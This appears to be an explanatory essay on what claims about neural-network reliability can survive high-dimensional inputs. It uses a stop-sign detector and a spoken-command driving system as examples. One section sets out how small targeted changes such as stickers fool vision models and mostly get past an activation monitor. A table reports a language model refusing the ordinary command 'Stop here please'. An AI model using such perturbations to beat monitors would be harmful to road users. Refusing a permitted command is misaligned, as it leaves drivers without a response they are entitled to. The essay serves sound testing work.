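Images in the same cell can differ in every respect that the table leaves out. Suppose 2% of the signs in one cell have a sticker across the lettering, and the detector misses all of those and finds all the others. The cell's true miss rate is 2%, well within SR1. A random sample of 59 images has a 30% chance of including no stickers, and a larger sample would only give stronger evidence that the cell passes.

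The result is correct as an average, but a 5% limit still allows the detector to fail on every image in a group that makes up almost 5% of the total. If that group consists of images of particular signs, the failures affect some drivers more than others. Someone who passes one of those signs on the way to work could experience the failure every day.

If such a group makes up 0.1% of a cell, the team must randomly sample 2,995 images from that cell for a 95% chance of drawing even one example. Showing that SR1 holds within the group takes 59 examples, or about 59,000 images from the cell. Someone must also first think to label the feature that defines the group. Adding a two-valued feature to the table doubles the number of cells, so adding ten multiplies it by 1,024.

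Unlisted features often matter because a network has learned to use something its developers didn't intend. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background to identify bears. Tests would not reveal this if the bears in the test images also stood in snow. A stop-sign detector could likewise depend on the pole or the shape of the junction.

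An out-of-distribution detector may not help with such a feature. According to the National Academies, networks learn to represent only the aspects of images that their training task requires. If a new object differs from the training examples in some other way, its internal representation may look familiar, and the detector will then accept it. The National Academies also warn that an open environment such as a public road will produce new objects even while the system stays within its operating domain.

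### Small changes chosen to cause an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Such inputs exist even in regions where the model performs well on average. A simplified calculation shows why they are easier to create in high dimensions.

Suppose that, close to one image, the detector's confidence in a stop sign behaves like a weighted sum of the *n* pixel values. All the weights have the same size *w*, but some are positive and some negative. Now change every value by two grey levels. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the sum is 2*w*√*n*. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of its weight, all the effects add up, and the change is 2*wn*. The targeted change is therefore √*n* times as strong as a typical random one:

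- 2 times for four input parameters;
- 30 times for the battery estimator's 900 numbers;
- 960 times for a 640 × 480 colour image.

Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly. The fast gradient sign method relies on this to choose its changes. Sahu and Carlan used it to make their recogniser report stop signs that weren't there. They then added a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. Among the images it accepted, the miss rate in snow fell from 32.6% to 7.9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 25.82% to about 22.5%.

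Strong random noise can also degrade a model's performance. Sahu and Carlan added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images for their railway-track model, and its overlap score fell from 57.89% to less than 5%. Tests with random noise can find this kind of weakness, but they will almost never find a targeted change.

A report can therefore truthfully state that the detector misses at most 5% of signs in a region, even if almost every image in the region has a close neighbour that the detector gets wrong. It can't claim that every image in the region is safe. The National Academies report that models have not far exceeded 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to adversarial changes. Formal methods can certify resistance only to narrow kinds of change, so developers of large networks have to rely on tests.

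How much this matters for a stop-sign detector depends on the threat. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, so an attacker would not need access to the camera. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) separate functional testing from security testing in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. For functional testing, they consider correct behaviour on ordinary and borderline inputs at least as important as resistance to manipulation. A report should state whether its claims cover deliberate changes, because the evidence for ordinary driving does not cover them.

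Zhao and colleagues find a reliability model unconvincing if it leaves out robustness, so their method estimates the proportion of inputs near a known example that cause errors. This estimate is easier to support than a claim that no nearby input causes an error.

### Natural images fill only a small part of pixel space

The pixel count overstates the problem in one respect, because a camera on a car produces only a small fraction of the possible pixel arrays. The images it does produce vary in a limited number of ways, for example as a sign comes closer or the light fades. This regularity helps to explain how a network can learn from only tens of thousands of images.

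The remaining space is still large. If 30 numbers were enough to describe a scene with a stop sign, and ten levels of each mattered, there would be 10³⁰ combinations.

The boundary of the set of natural images is unknown. No formula can determine whether an array of pixels is a possible photograph from a car's camera. A team can train a generative model to imitate such photographs, but the model will reproduce the gaps in its training data. If all the data came from daytime filming, the model would exclude night scenes. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to formally specify even that an image contains a car. No one can therefore check exactly which images a claim about "all natural images of stop signs" covers.

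Testers can still use this structure to choose better tests. Kim and colleagues' method, Input Domain Coverage, uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, to reduce each image to a short list of numbers. It then measures how many combinations of these numbers the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the numbers need not correspond to anything a person can name, and a platform's designers can't restrict driving to conditions where, for example, the seventh number is low.

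Full coverage of such a compressed space can also be based on very little evidence. Kim and colleagues applied a different method, which groups similar images, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and obtained 40 groups, so one image from each group, 40 in total, was enough for full coverage. Even if those 40 images were a random sample and the network labelled them all correctly, they would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 7.2%. The same result on all 10,000 images would lower that limit to 0.03%.

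### Average error does not depend on dimension

A claim about average error avoids the count altogether. Suppose a team fixes its model and then tests it on *n* independent images drawn at random from actual use. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

This margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.2 for 10,000. Neither the formula nor the calculation behind the 59 failure-free tests includes the number of pixels. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends mainly on how many people answer.

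The guarantee holds only if inputs in operation follow the distribution that the team sampled. Cima and colleagues make this a precondition for guarantees in aviation, and the National Academies describe three ways it can fail. The training data may cover part of the operating domain poorly, simulated data may differ from real data, or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital with many rural patients uses a system trained on data from a university hospital. Networks tend to make more errors on rare cases, so the average error rate rises when those cases become common.

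If the probability of every possible set of images differs by at most δ between testing and use, the error rate can rise by at most δ. This bound seldom helps with images. Suppose a new camera has one dead pixel that always reads zero. Zeros at that pixel were rare in testing, but now every image has one, so δ is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of almost 100%. One dead pixel would probably do no harm, but showing this requires new tests or an engineering argument.

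### Bounds calculated from the training data

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. If such bounds were tight, a supplier could make a claim about unseen images without a large test set.

The simplest version depends on how many bits, *b*, it takes to store the model. For *n* training images and 95% confidence, the gap is at most

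√((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*).

For a hypothetical detector with 10 million 32-bit parameters, trained on 52,000 images, the formula gives a gap of up to 4,600 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To reduce the gap to 5 points, the team would need about 44 billion images, or a network that fits into about 370 bits.

Researchers have developed many bounds that use other properties of the model and its training, and these can be much tighter. The MLEAP Consortium tested several of them on its aviation tasks. Some gave precise limits on the generalisation gap for networks of moderate size, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model with a better bound may generalise worse.

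All of these bounds depend on assumptions about the data. The MLEAP Consortium recommends supplementing them with statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. A team that can obtain 10,000 independent test images can more simply use the margin of 1.2 points, which applies to a network of any size.

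### Coverage measured inside the network

Testers of conventional software measure how much of a program's code their tests execute. Neuron coverage, the equivalent for neural networks, is the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that at least one test activates above a threshold. If high coverage meant that few failures remained, a team could report it without describing the input space.

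High coverage is easy to reach. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two images were enough to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The paper also cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. As its title indicates, the paper reports only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports early experiments that found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs.

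In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), the researchers grouped misclassified images that seemed to share a cause and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group. On average, the retrained networks correctly labelled 67% to 69% of the group's remaining images but only 28% to 30% of the images in other groups, which suggests that the groups reflected shared causes, though imperfectly.

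They then drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the number of faults found. A value of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Their results for four combinations of network and dataset include:

| Measure | Rank correlation with faults found |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 to 0.29, statistically significant in 2 of 20 comparisons |
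| Strong neuron activation coverage, on LeNet-1 | −0.28 with 100 images, 0.27 with 200, both significant |
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 to 0.39 |

Strong neuron activation coverage counts neurons whose outputs exceed their usual maximum. On LeNet-1, higher coverage was associated with fewer faults in sets of 100 images but more faults in sets of 200. In sets of 1,000, the correlation was negative again, though not statistically significant. Geometric diversity, which measures how varied the images are without using the tested network's neurons, was the most consistent metric. Even its highest correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings.

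In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept that earlier measures of neuron coverage had little connection with the quality of a test set. They propose Neural Coverage, which measures how the outputs of neurons in each layer vary together. They report that it correlates significantly with test diversity for both images and text, and that tests generated using it exposed more varied errors.

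Kim and colleagues dispute that this variance-based score measures coverage. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in one neuron, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls despite the extra tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to report what percentage of the testing is complete.

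The two groups also disagree about what makes a good test set. Yuan and colleagues treated slightly altered images as weak tests if the alterations didn't change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such images exposed 46 of 101 deliberately faulty networks, while the original images exposed 44. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better tests, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse. Kim and colleagues do, however, call Yuan and colleagues' experiment on generating new tests properly designed.

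Coverage measures may therefore help a team find failures, but tests that exercise 95% of a network don't support a claim that a requirement holds. Kim and colleagues point out that a test set of only difficult cases may find many faults while covering little of the input space.

### Spoken commands and language models

Text adds a different problem because a domain of text may be infinite. ISO/IEC gives the set of all valid English sentences as an example. Developers can make the domain finite by setting a maximum length, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words still allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words.

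Text also lacks a natural measure of small change. Shifting an image's pixels by two grey levels rarely alters what the image shows, but changing one word can reverse an instruction, as when "turn left" becomes "turn right". To test robustness on text, somebody must therefore decide which changes preserve the meaning.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* illustrates these difficulties with an experiment on Talk2Drive, open-source software that lets a driver give a car spoken instructions. A speech recogniser called Whisper transcribes the words, and a language model turns the transcript into a command script. The researchers spoke 30 commands for each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. Only some of their findings help to define an input space:

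| Finding | Does it bear on the input space? |
|---|---|
| Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a change to the left lane | Yes: the sound and the transcript each need limits |
| After "The front vehicle is weird", three models changed lane and one adjusted the speed | Yes: no requirement defines the right response |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo refused "Stop here please" | Yes: it is a known failure on a specific and essential command |
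| Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 103 seconds to respond | Not by itself: response time is a separate requirement |
| The models agreed with a set of keyword rules on 57% to 70% of commands | No: the rules do not define correct behaviour |

The transcription errors show why a report can't define the input space by the driver's words alone. Whisper's average word error rate ranged from 9% to 17% between runs, even with a noise-cancelling microphone. In one run it shortened "You drive too aggressively" to "drive too aggressively", which turned a complaint into an instruction. All four models still chose to adjust the speed. In another run it transcribed an English sentence as Welsh, and the model still issued a command. A useful report would specify the accents, noise levels and microphones tested, and require the system to reject empty or implausible transcripts.

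Engineers can't test how a car responds to a vague command until they have decided what it should do. If a driver calls another vehicle "weird", for example, the engineers need to either define the response, perhaps a request for clarification, or exclude such remarks from the commands the system may act on.

The 103-second delay would make the model unusable for steering, whatever the driver said. It would be relevant to the input space only if certain commands caused it, and a report could then list those commands. The agreement rates don't show where the models work, because the keyword rules and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes. The researchers present the experiment as evidence that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

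The language model also receives instructions from the software and may receive a record of earlier exchanges. The researchers switched off this record. A product that used it would have a larger input space, because the same words could follow many different conversations. Adding camera input multiplies the number of cells again. Thirty commands and Hawkins's 1,728 visual conditions make 51,840 combinations, even without varying the wording, voice or background noise.

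A manufacturer can reduce the problem by letting the car act only on a fixed list of spoken commands and having it ask the driver to confirm any that affect steering or speed. The audio input is still high-dimensional, but a team can test each command on the list with a range of speakers and noise levels.

### Which claims survive

Schnitzer and colleagues regard an overall measurement of robustness as generally impractical, and recommend dividing the question until it concerns specific, well-defined conditions. The same applies to a report on the input space. Whether a claim can survive high dimension depends largely on whether it concerns every input, an average or a particular example:

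| Kind of claim | Does it survive? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The component is correct for every input in the region | No, for images and free text | A global proof, which is practical only for small systems with meaningful inputs |
| The tests covered a stated share of all possible images | No | Nothing useful: the share is close to zero |
| The average error in a named condition is below a limit | Yes | Independent tests from the distribution in use |
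| No group within the condition has a higher error rate | Only for groups that the team listed | Enough tests of each group |
| The answer stays the same for a defined change to one image | Yes, for that image | A proof, usually for a small network |
| High neuron coverage shows that the requirement holds | No | A reliable link between coverage and failures, which researchers have not established |
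| The component fails on this input | Yes | One reproducible failure |
| The component fails often in this condition | Yes | A random sample from the condition |

One missed sign proves that the detector can fail, however many other images exist. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a list of insufficiencies, and its entries remain valid even when the input space is very high-dimensional, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

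For the stop-sign detector, a supportable claim might read: "We tested version 3.2 on one random image from each of 10,000 British stop signs, in visibility of at least 350 metres. It missed 1.0% of the signs. With 95% confidence, its average miss rate in these conditions is below 2.3%. The claim does not cover deliberate alterations, other cameras or the miss rate for any particular kind of sign."
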